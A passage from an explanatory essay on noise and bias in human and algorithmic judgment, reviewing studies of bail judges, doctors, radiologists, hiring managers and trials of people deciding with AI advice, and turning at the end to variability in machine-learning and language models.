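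The comparison can test whether a model would choose additional people to jail better than strict judges do, but not what would happen if the model freed people whom even lenient judges jail. It also counts the lenient judge's first 100 choices toward the model's results, so it is fair only if lenient judges are no better than strict ones at identifying the riskiest defendants.

Noise in past decisions can help an algorithm correct the bias in them. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, the economist Bo Cowgill models an algorithm that learns from the decisions of biased recruiters. If the recruiters always rejected a certain kind of applicant, the records would hold no evidence that such applicants could do the job. A noisy recruiter occasionally accepts one, and the algorithm can learn from the result. In the model, machine learning can therefore improve most on decision-makers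 who are both noisy and biased. Cowgill expects the algorithm to reduce the bias in practice but not eliminate it.

### Bail in New York

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the decision should depend only on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The study used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

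In one simulation, letting the model decide whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. A city could also choose an option between these two extremes, with smaller reductions in both crime and jailing.

Part of the estimated gain rests on assumptions about what people jailed by judges would have done if released. The simulation also assumes that the model's recommendations are always followed. And judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome the model predicts, which economists call the omitted payoffs problem. For example, a judge who tolerates missed court dates but worries about violence might seem to make poor predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that every category of crime fell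 in the simulation, including violent crime, and that the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

The gains were possible because the judges had often ranked defendants' risk wrongly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* that the judges jailed about 10 percent of the defendants whose risk was close to zero, yet released nearly half of some groups with a risk as high as four in five. Releasing some of the low-risk defendants and jailing some of the high-risk ones instead would reduce both jailing and missed court dates.

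These percentages alone don't show whether noise or bias was responsible. Judges who weighed every fact correctly, but whose severity changed with their mood, would jail some safe defendants and release some risky ones. Perfectly consistent judges who gave too little weight to an important fact would do the same.

### The judges against a model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues repeated Goldberg's experiment with court records. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and used it to rank defendants by how likely a judge was to jail them, given the facts on file. They then compared the results of following this ranking with the results of the judges' actual decisions.

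The model that imitated the judges did better than the judges themselves, even though a judge sees the defendant, hears the lawyers and may notice things that no database contains. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges' inconsistency did more harm than their private information did good.

The result is consistent with judges having useful private information, because a judge can make a prediction worse by giving accurate information too much weight. Suppose a judge raises the estimated risk by 10 percentage points whenever a defendant seems defiant, and defiant defendants miss court 3 points more often than their files suggest. Ignoring the defiance would leave the estimate 3 points too low, a squared error of 9, while the judge's adjustment makes it 7 points too high, a squared error of 49.

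The general rule is simple. Let *m* be the prediction from the file, *d* the judge's departure from it and *y* the outcome. If the departures average zero, they change the mean squared error by

variance(*d*) − 2 × covariance(*d*, *y* − *m*)

The departures reduce error only if, for every 10 points by which a judge departs from the file's prediction, the true risk differs from that prediction by an average of more than 5 points in the same direction. Judges who react to real signals more than twice as strongly as they should would predict more accurately by ignoring them.

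This result is the best evidence from real professional decisions for Kahneman's explanation of why algorithms outperform people. But Kleinberg and colleagues use "noise" to mean more than unwanted scatter, including features of a case that judges notice and overweight, such as the defendant's appearance. If all judges are harsher on scruffy-looking defendants, they share an error, and each would repeat it on seeing the same defendant again. The imitation avoids this error only because the database doesn't record appearance. An imitation trained on many judges' decisions also smooths out the differences between them, so removing level noise and pattern noise may contribute as much to its success as removing any one judge's inconsistency.

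The model that imitated the judges still performed worse than the model trained on outcomes. Both models were free of noise and used only the file, so the difference comes from how the judges typically weigh the facts on file, which the imitation copies.

### Mistakes that the file predicts

Emergency doctors face a decision much like the bail judge's. When a patient might be having a heart attack, they must decide whether to order further tests, which are expensive and can be risky. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict each patient's probability of a heart attack and compared its predictions with the doctors' testing decisions.

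They found that doctors made errors in both directions. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who got no benefit from the test. They also left many predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. Records of this later harm partly solve the problem of missing outcomes, because an untested patient who has a heart attack at home will often still appear in them.

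A doctor might still have had good reasons for not testing a particular patient. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients arrive on one shift or another largely by luck, so the comparison doesn't depend on why a doctor tested one patient and not another. It confirmed that the doctors were testing the wrong patients.

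Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that financial incentives can't easily explain the pattern, because a doctor paid for each test would test too many patients overall, not too many of one kind and too few of another. They attribute the pattern to systematic errors of judgment, but noise would also produce errors in both directions, since a doctor with random lapses would test some safe patients and miss some sick ones. The better evidence of systematic error is that the mistakes were linked to information in patients' records. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms that are striking or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain, and seemed to use too simple a model of risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive.

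If most doctors share these errors, neither a panel of doctors nor a model of a doctor's judgments would remove them. A model trained on outcomes can correct them, and it can also use combinations of facts in the same file that doctors ignore. The study therefore suggests that algorithms can help in both these ways, as well as by removing noise.

Proving that a particular official makes predictable mistakes is harder, because almost any decision could be right for someone with unusual aims or private information. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that allows for both. As UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains in a report on New York bail, the test starts by assuming that a judge forms accurate expectations from the file and some information only the judge sees, and chooses whatever best serves the judge's own aims. If no version of this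 assumption fits the judge's decisions, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

Suppose a judge has released many defendants from group B, and 35 percent of them missed court. The same judge has jailed many defendants from group A. We can't observe whether they would have missed court, but the records of more lenient judges, who released similar people, show that at most 20 percent would have. If the judge cares equally about missed court dates in both groups, then information that only the judge had can't justify these decisions. A judge with accurate expectations would have released some of the people jailed from group A before releasing the riskiest people from group B.

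Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes of this kind, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The Jerusalem Post reports 32 percent for one version of the test, with mistakes affecting roughly 24 to 30 percent of defendants. The 20 percent is a minimum because Rambachan gives judges the benefit of the doubt about everything the test can't measure, so judges who pass may still have predicted poorly.

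Noise alone can also produce mistakes that count as "systematic" here. Suppose 15 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would miss court if released, and a judge decides every case by tossing a coin. About 30 percent of the people released from group B would miss court, compared with 15 percent of those jailed from group A, so the judge would fail the test. An observer with the file could predict which of the coin's decisions were likely to be wrong, although the coin has no bias against either group. The estimate of 20 percent is therefore evidence that many judges make poor use of the file, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from consistently giving information the wrong weight and how much comes from inconsistency.

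Records can thus identify the mistakes that follow from recorded facts. What remains is harder to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, describe the two kinds of prediction as

machine's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, ε)

Here *X* stands for the recorded facts, *U* for useful facts that only the judge sees, such as signs of remorse, and ε for noise, including fatigue and striking cues with little predictive value. The machine turns facts into predictions using *f*, and the judge does so using *g*. The judge then makes a decision, which may also reflect aims such as punishment or deterrence. The records contain *X*, the decision and some of the outcomes. When a decision differs from what one would expect from *X*, the records don't show whether the reason was *U*, ε or another aim.

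### Skill among radiologists

Differences between professionals are just as hard to interpret. If one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in twice as many patients as a colleague does, a noise audit would record a difference in level. The usual explanation is that one is more cautious than the other. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) also considered the possibility that one is better at reading scans.

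The two explanations predict different patterns of missed cases. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 scans from similar groups of patients, and 50 patients in each group have pneumonia. If the radiologists differ only in caution, the one who diagnoses more patients will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real cases. If that radiologist also misses more real cases, caution can't be the whole explanation. Chan and colleagues studied more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases and found that the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it.

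They estimated that differences in skill explained 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Skill explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in missed cases, according to a summary by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. "Skill" here means diagnostic accuracy. A less skilled radiologist might see less in the scan, or might read the same scan differently from day to day, so low skill could be either missing information or noise in the error equation.

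The radiologists considered it worse to miss a case of pneumonia than to diagnose one that wasn't there. Those who know that their readings are unreliable therefore have good reason to diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence, so some of the apparent difference in severity between radiologists is a sensible response to a difference in accuracy.

Making everyone follow the same standard reduces noise, but it can make decisions worse when people differ in skill. A guideline that fixed a single threshold for diagnosing pneumonia would make less accurate radiologists miss more cases, because they could no longer adjust their threshold to compensate for their lower accuracy. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, policies that improved skill did better than uniform guidelines. A consistent algorithm avoids the problem only if it also reads scans well.

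Chan and colleagues also warn that ignoring differences in skill can badly mislead researchers who compare officials with different tendencies. The comparison between strict and lenient judges could have this problem. If lenient judges are more skilled, they will be better at choosing the first people to jail, and a researcher who adds the model's choices to theirs will overestimate the model. The researcher will underestimate it if lenient judges are less skilled.

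### What happens when people can overrule the tool

Simulations assume that an algorithm makes the decision, but in most courts and firms that use one, a person sees its recommendation and can overrule it. These overrides test whether people have useful information that the algorithm lacks, since they should overrule it mainly when they do.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. They measured worker quality mainly by how long each person stayed, because training took up a substantial part of a typical worker's time in the job. People hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than people hired without it. Managers could still make exceptions and hire a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to make the most exceptions hired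 workers who left sooner. If managers had made these exceptions because they noticed something valuable in interviews, those workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes. However, their comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, or that the mistakes were noise. A manager might consistently favour people with similar hobbies, for example, and make worse hires whatever their mood. Some exceptions may also have served aims that length of service doesn't measure.

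*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, develops a way to measure the quality of each bail judge's overrides of an algorithm, even though nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Most of them chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

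For most judges, overrides added noise or error and little useful information. This supports Kahneman's view that people who are free to overrule an algorithm will do so too often and for poor reasons. But a minority of judges beat the algorithm, which counts against replacing people "whenever possible". Among many judges, a few will do so by luck, but Angelova and colleagues found signs that luck was not the whole explanation. The successful judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. Such overreaction can make predictions worse even when the information is true. A court that could identify the successful judges from their past cases might let them overrule the algorithm and ask the others to follow it.

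Judges can also overrule a tool because they disagree with its purpose. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing after courts began giving judges a score for each offender's risk of committing another crime. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores and shorter ones to offenders with low scores. But they also systematically departed from the recommendations, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

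In one important departure, the judges continued to be lenient with young offenders, who tend to get high scores because they are more likely to commit further crimes. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as a prediction mistake, and some of it would look like noise if judges differed in how lenient they were, but it may be neither. Stevenson and Doleac suggested in an earlier version of their paper that such conflicts between aims may have led other studies to overestimate how badly judges predict. The same concern applies to Rambachan's test if the groups it compares differ in ways that matter to a judge for reasons other than risk.

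A recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions that judges made with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who frees someone who then commits a crime can expect less blame if the official tool advised release. This effect moves judges toward the tool's recommendation whether or not its predictions are better than theirs.

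It is less clear whether these tools made different judges' decisions more alike. A recommendation gives every judge the same starting point, which should reduce noise if they all follow it. But suppose a tool recommends jail for 20 of every 100 defendants. If one judge accepts all its advice and another frees half of those 20, the first jails twice as many people as the second, so the decisions still depend on who hears the case. Angelova and colleagues found a sharp division between good and bad overrides, which suggests that judges still differed in how they used the same advice. Studies of average sentences and crime rates can't show whether two judges have become more likely to treat the same defendant alike.

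Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools of this kind have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and report that judges often override them. Most of the tools are simpler than the model in the New York simulation: they are actuarial formulas with a few inputs, such as age and criminal record. The reviewers found only one clear case of a more advanced machine-learning model in official use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

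A common measure of a bail tool's accuracy is how often it gives a defendant who goes on to fail a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and one review of six bail tools found values of 64 to 73 percent. Evidence on whether machine learning does much better in this field is mixed, perhaps because the files contain so few facts. Where files contain few facts, an algorithm's advantage over judges is more likely to come from using familiar facts consistently and with better weights than from finding patterns nobody had suspected.

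### Two consistent tools, two answers

Consistency doesn't determine what a tool should recommend, as two bail algorithms in New York City show. The city had used the first to advise judges since 2003 and later asked the University of Chicago Crime Lab to help replace it. Ludwig and colleagues compared the two tools on the same recent cases. The old one recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants, and the new one for 83.9 and 83.5 percent, respectively.

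Neither tool has any noise, but they disagree about roughly half of all Black defendants. Part of the difference comes from the designers' choice to have the new tool recommend as many releases as possible without increasing the rate of missed court dates and new crimes. A city that cared less about reducing jailing and more about preventing missed court dates could set the tool to recommend fewer releases.

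The gain from the new tool also depends on how judges respond to its advice. Ludwig and colleagues assumed that judges who received the advice would achieve only a quarter of the benefit of letting the algorithm decide. On that assumption, the city would jail about 1,000 fewer people a year. They based this on a simulation and some early statistics, while a formal evaluation was still under way.

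### Advisers who know more than the file

Private information is probably more valuable in jobs where the professional gets to know the person. A bail judge sees a defendant soon after arrest, while a college adviser may meet the same student many times. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm that flagged students at risk of failing or dropping out. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded what they did at each one, choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as suggesting career counselling or correcting a student's schedule.

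The researchers checked whether these actions were related to the students' later results in ways that the facts available to an algorithm could not explain. If two students look identical on file, and the adviser's choice of which one to help is related to how they do later, the adviser may have known something that wasn't in the file. Five of the 20 actions showed such a link, and together they made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' written comments often mentioned money problems, career plans and family circumstances, which fits the idea that they knew things the file didn't contain.

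The programme as a whole raised the graduation rate at Georgia State. The university had assigned students to it at random, and after six years the rate was 7 percent higher among those who took part. But none of the other 10 institutions in the trial had significant gains, so the software and the written procedure can't have been enough by themselves.

The link between actions and results does not by itself show expertise. An adviser's help can change how a student does, so the link could appear even if the adviser had chosen students at random. Schechtman and colleagues proved that no analysis of such records alone can establish that advisers directed their help to the right students. To find out, a university would have to run an experiment that varies which students receive which kind of help, or whether the adviser's own knowledge affects the choice.

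## Trials in which people decide with AI advice

Court and hospital records rarely show what an official would have decided about the same case without a tool. A randomised trial can estimate this, because chance alone determines which cases come with AI advice. If AI improves decisions mainly by removing noise, three things should happen in such trials:

- People who see the advice should agree more with one another.
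- Gains should be largest where unaided people disagree most.
- Even mildly biased advice should make people more accurate.

### What advice should do to noise

The building firm example shows where these predictions come from. Its estimators have a bias of 5 days and noise of 12, and its algorithm always overestimates by 8 days. Suppose each estimator sees the algorithm's figure before making a final estimate, and chooses the midpoint between that figure and their own. The estimators' bias rises to 6.5 days, but their noise falls to 6. Their mean squared error drops from 169 to about 78, even though the algorithm is more biased than they were.

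Estimators who already agreed closely would not benefit. If their noise had been only 4 days, the same advice would have raised their error from 41 to about 46, because it would have added more error through bias than it removed by reducing noise.

Closer agreement alone is weak evidence for the noise explanation, because people also agree more when advice gives them all the same new information, and they can agree on a wrong answer. A good test therefore has to measure both accuracy and scatter, but the best-known trials have mainly measured accuracy.

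### A biased assistant for forecasters

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran an early test of biased advice, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, and gave everyone a chat assistant. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models. They instructed the assistant in one group to reason like a superforecaster, and in the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group used a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

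The overconfident assistant was biased, although Schoenegger and colleagues call it "noise". When they asked it for its own forecasts, all six were too high.

The average error was 24 percent lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28 percent lower with the biased assistant. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. The table shows the results for the biased assistant. Its unit for each question is the standard deviation of the control group's errors, so the control group's spread is always 1.

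| Quantity | Assistant's own forecast | Average error, control group | Average error, biased assistant | Spread of errors, biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 57% too high | 1.99 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
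| AI papers posted in a month | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

These results fit the prediction that biased advice can help. The spread in the size of people's errors, which is different from the spread in their forecasts, also fell on every question. On the exchange rate question, the average error rose despite the smaller spread, which is what should happen when advice adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise.

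The result could have explanations other than noise removal. Someone with no idea how many planes are in the air can learn the rough scale even from a forecast that is 46 percent too high. The control group's assistant was also a weaker model, so the trial can't separate the effect of seeing a forecast from the effect of talking to a better model. The trial didn't include a group with no assistant.

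The Bitcoin question distorted the overall comparison. Many participants may have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The biased group's median forecast was about 100,000 times as high as the other groups' and closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they consider it plausible.

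The same analysis shows how advice can replace scattered errors with a shared one. On the remaining five questions, the median forecast had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 in the superforecasting group and 0.28 in the group with the biased assistant. Individual members of the biased group were more accurate than those in the control group, but their errors tended to be in the same direction, while the control group's largely cancelled out. This result depends on leaving out the Bitcoin question. With it included, the biased group's median was the most accurate of the three.

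The building firm would face the same problem if its estimators deferred completely to the algorithm. Four independent estimators have an average error of 61. If all four adopt the algorithm's figure, the error is 64, and it would still be 64 with 100 estimators, because another opinion copied from the same advice adds no information. If each moves only halfway toward the algorithm, the error of their average is about 51, lower than either.

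The trial did not clearly support the prediction that gains are largest where people disagree most. Neither assistant helped less-skilled forecasters significantly more than skilled ones, or helped significantly more on the questions that participants found hardest. But skill and difficulty are only rough indicators of how much people disagree.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger test with professionals. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various medical conditions in patients from 324 past cases. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. In different versions of the task, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

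Most of the radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The AI was a machine-learning model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it did not use the clinical history. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

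The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3 percent but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that advice helps mainly by removing noise. If every radiologist had moved 18.3 percent of the way toward the AI's figure, the standard deviation of their answers would have fallen by the same percentage and the squared noise by about a third. Either the noise fell by less than this, or something offset the benefit. Agarwal and colleagues' main results cover accuracy and the use of the advice, but not how much radiologists disagreed with each other with and without it.

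They found a likely candidate in the way radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. Their model of a radiologist's final estimate is

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence can be added. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*), and would count only what the AI adds to their own examination. Radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion, with estimates of 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although it was based on the same X-ray.

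For example, suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's risk at 10 percent, and the AI estimates 50 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's figure rises to about 17 percent. But if the AI based its higher estimate on a faint shadow that the radiologist had already examined and dismissed, the figure should not have risen at all.

In the experiment, when the AI predicted a 20 to 60 percent chance that a condition was present, radiologists raised their estimates on average. The best use of all the information would have lowered them, so the advice introduced an upward bias. The advice made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability was very low and less accurate when it was intermediate, and the two effects cancelled out.

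The AI also seemed to help radiologists who were unsure and to harm those who were confident that a condition was absent. This appears to support the prediction that gains are largest where unaided judgment is least reliable, though part of the pattern could be chance. A radiologist who happens to give an unusual answer will probably give a more typical one on a second reading, with or without AI.

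In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the same experiment and reduced this problem by measuring each radiologist's ability on other patients. Across 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Among radiologists who were equally good at judging their own accuracy, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. When the analysis did not adjust for how well radiologists judged their own accuracy, the difference was half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

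This only loosely supports the noise explanation, because a radiologist can be inaccurate through noise, bias or lack of knowledge. Martin also plots how widely average accuracy varied between radiologists with and without AI, but radiologists with similar accuracy don't necessarily agree. Two radiologists who are each right on 90 percent of the findings could disagree on anywhere from none to 20 percent of them.

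### Uneven reliance as a source of noise

Agarwal and colleagues estimated separately how much weight each radiologist gave the AI's advice and found differences that the average does not show. Only 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

Such differences can create new noise. Suppose half the building firm's estimators adopt the algorithm's figure and the other half ignore it. The average weight on the advice is still one-half, but the squared noise is now about 74, compared with 36 when everyone meets the algorithm halfway. If *w* is the weight that an estimator gives the advice, and it doesn't depend on the estimator's own figure, then

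noise² = average of (1 − *w*)² × σ² + variance(*w*) × (*a* − *m*)²

Here σ is the noise in the unaided estimates, *a* is the advice and *m* is the average unaided estimate. The σ² term is the noise that remains from the unaided estimates. The variance(*w*) term is new noise, which grows with the square of the gap between *a* and *m*.

Advice can therefore increase scatter when it surprises people who would otherwise have agreed. Suppose the estimators put one job at 40 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the algorithm predicts 70. If half accept the algorithm's figure and half ignore it, the standard deviation rises to almost 16 days. A client's estimate now depends less on how the estimator judges the job and more on whether the estimator trusts the algorithm.

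Hospital data suggest that professionals differ this much in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system gradually introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The study covered more than 100,000 scans from normal work, but it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it found no clot and 84 percent of the time when it flagged one. Some rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all.

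Not all of that difference is noise. Radiologists are right to reject a flag when the AI is wrong, and they may differ in skill or in the scans they receive.

The radiologists rejected 30 percent of flagged cases at first and 12 percent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The drop in rejections doesn't show how much the radiologists agreed with one another. Two radiologists reading the same flagged scan would have disagreed 42 percent of the time at first and 21 percent later if every flagged scan was equally likely to be rejected, but never if they all rejected the same scans. The drop also doesn't show that diagnoses improved, since radiologists may have been accepting more of the AI's correct findings, more of its mistakes, or both.

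### Judges with a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of advice on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated a risk score for every arrested person but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The score comes from an actuarial formula that uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return.

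The advice had little effect on the overall pattern of decisions. In the first 1,891 cases, judges released 705 people on a signature when they saw the score and 705 when they did not.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' individual decisions with the tool's recommendations. Judges matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when they had. The share of decisions that turned out to be wrong did not change. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the advice and in 52 percent after seeing it. They therefore followed about half of the tool's stricter recommendations, so their decisions could still vary considerably from one to the next.

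*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which allow a rough check on variation. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the advice reduced release on a signature from 58 to 45 percent of cases. Low cash bail rose from 19 to 30 percent, and high cash bail from 23 to 25 percent. Two people chosen at random from this group would have received different types of decision about 57 percent of the time without the advice and about 65 percent with it. These people differed in other ways, so much of the variation may have been justified. Still, moving decisions toward a consistent formula doesn't necessarily make them more alike.

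A better measure would be whether AI advice leads different judges to treat similar people more alike, but the reported results concern accuracy, later behaviour and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say one of the main gaps in this research is how individual judges differ in their response to AI advice.

The tool's recommendations were free of noise, but Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated from the trial that following them automatically would have led to more wrong decisions than leaving the decisions to judges, for both missed court dates and new violent crime. The tool tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble if released. This bias was evidently large enough to outweigh any advantage from consistency. The comparison counts an unnecessary demand for bail and a mistaken release as equally bad, which a court might not.

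The advice didn't detectably change new crimes, missed court dates or days in jail. Griffin and colleagues suspect the score was poor at separating high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. They also estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even excellent advice could hardly have changed the outcomes.

### Results across many experiments

Other experiments, like the radiology and bail trials, have found that AI advice helps less than it could. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

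The meta-analysis measured gains in average performance, using the spread in performance between people as the unit. It did not test whether advice reduces that spread or whether it reduces disagreement about the same case, which is a different kind of scatter.

In more than 95 percent of the combinations of people and AI, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the AI alone did better than people alone, people using the AI lost part of the benefit, doing 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people alone did better than the AI, people using it did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone.

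In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. They would have scored the same 69 percent if they had followed the AI but reversed its answer on a random 9 percent of the reviews. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI, which would mean that their overrides contain information as well as noise.

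Experiments with newer AI show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the similarity to the earlier review makes a large error in the overall pattern less likely.

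In the newer review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating a rule that uses the AI's prediction to decide who reads each X-ray. For one common finding, the best rule gave some cases to the AI alone and most of the rest to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case, it reduced diagnostic errors and the time they spent. Such a rule also prevents uneven reliance on the AI from adding noise, because no radiologist decides when to follow it. Radiologists would still disagree about the cases left to them.

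## Tests of AI systems' own noise and shared errors

Giving a case to AI alone removes noise only if the AI would give the same answer again. Kahneman assumed it would, and a fixed formula with fixed inputs does. Machine-learning models trained on outcomes are usually as repeatable once trained, but chance during training affects which model a firm gets. Language models often give different answers to the same question.

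### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises Kahneman's book for treating all algorithms as noiseless. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules of a traditional program. Training often involves some randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

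Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. Income and repayment history are unrelated and equally useful for the prediction. One training run produces a model that gives income twice the weight of history, and another run does the reverse. Each model's scores have a correlation of .95 with those of the best formula, so the two are equally accurate. But their correlation with each other is only .80. If the bank approves the half of applicants with the highest scores, and the scores follow bell curves, the two models will disagree about 20 percent of applicants. Someone with a high income and a poor repayment history would get the loan under the first model but not the second.

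If one bank uses the first model and another uses the second, their disagreement is pattern noise. Such cases are probably common because many different sets of weights predict about equally well (the flat maximum that Dawes described).

The notice also points out that models trained on human judgments can learn the noise in them. One could say that such a model is itself noisy, or that it is noiseless but has turned the noise into bias. According to the notice, the second view contradicts the book's assumption that noise and bias contribute independently to error. The error equation still holds, because it only adds the two components and doesn't guarantee that reducing one leaves the other unchanged. But the objection counts against adopting an algorithm just because it is consistent.

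Models trained on noisy data can still work well, as Goldberg's equations did. Random variation in people's ratings largely cancels out when a simple model learns from many cases, but a flexible model trained on few cases may memorise that variation.

### Why language models' answers vary

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely word. One early choice can change the rest of the answer, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, which is occasion noise.

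Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely word, which makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a language model estimates how long the building firm's repair jobs will take, with no bias and a noise of 12 days. If the firm fixed the random numbers the software uses, each job would always get the same estimate, and a noise audit would find no scatter. But each estimate would still be a single random draw, so the mean squared error would still be 144.

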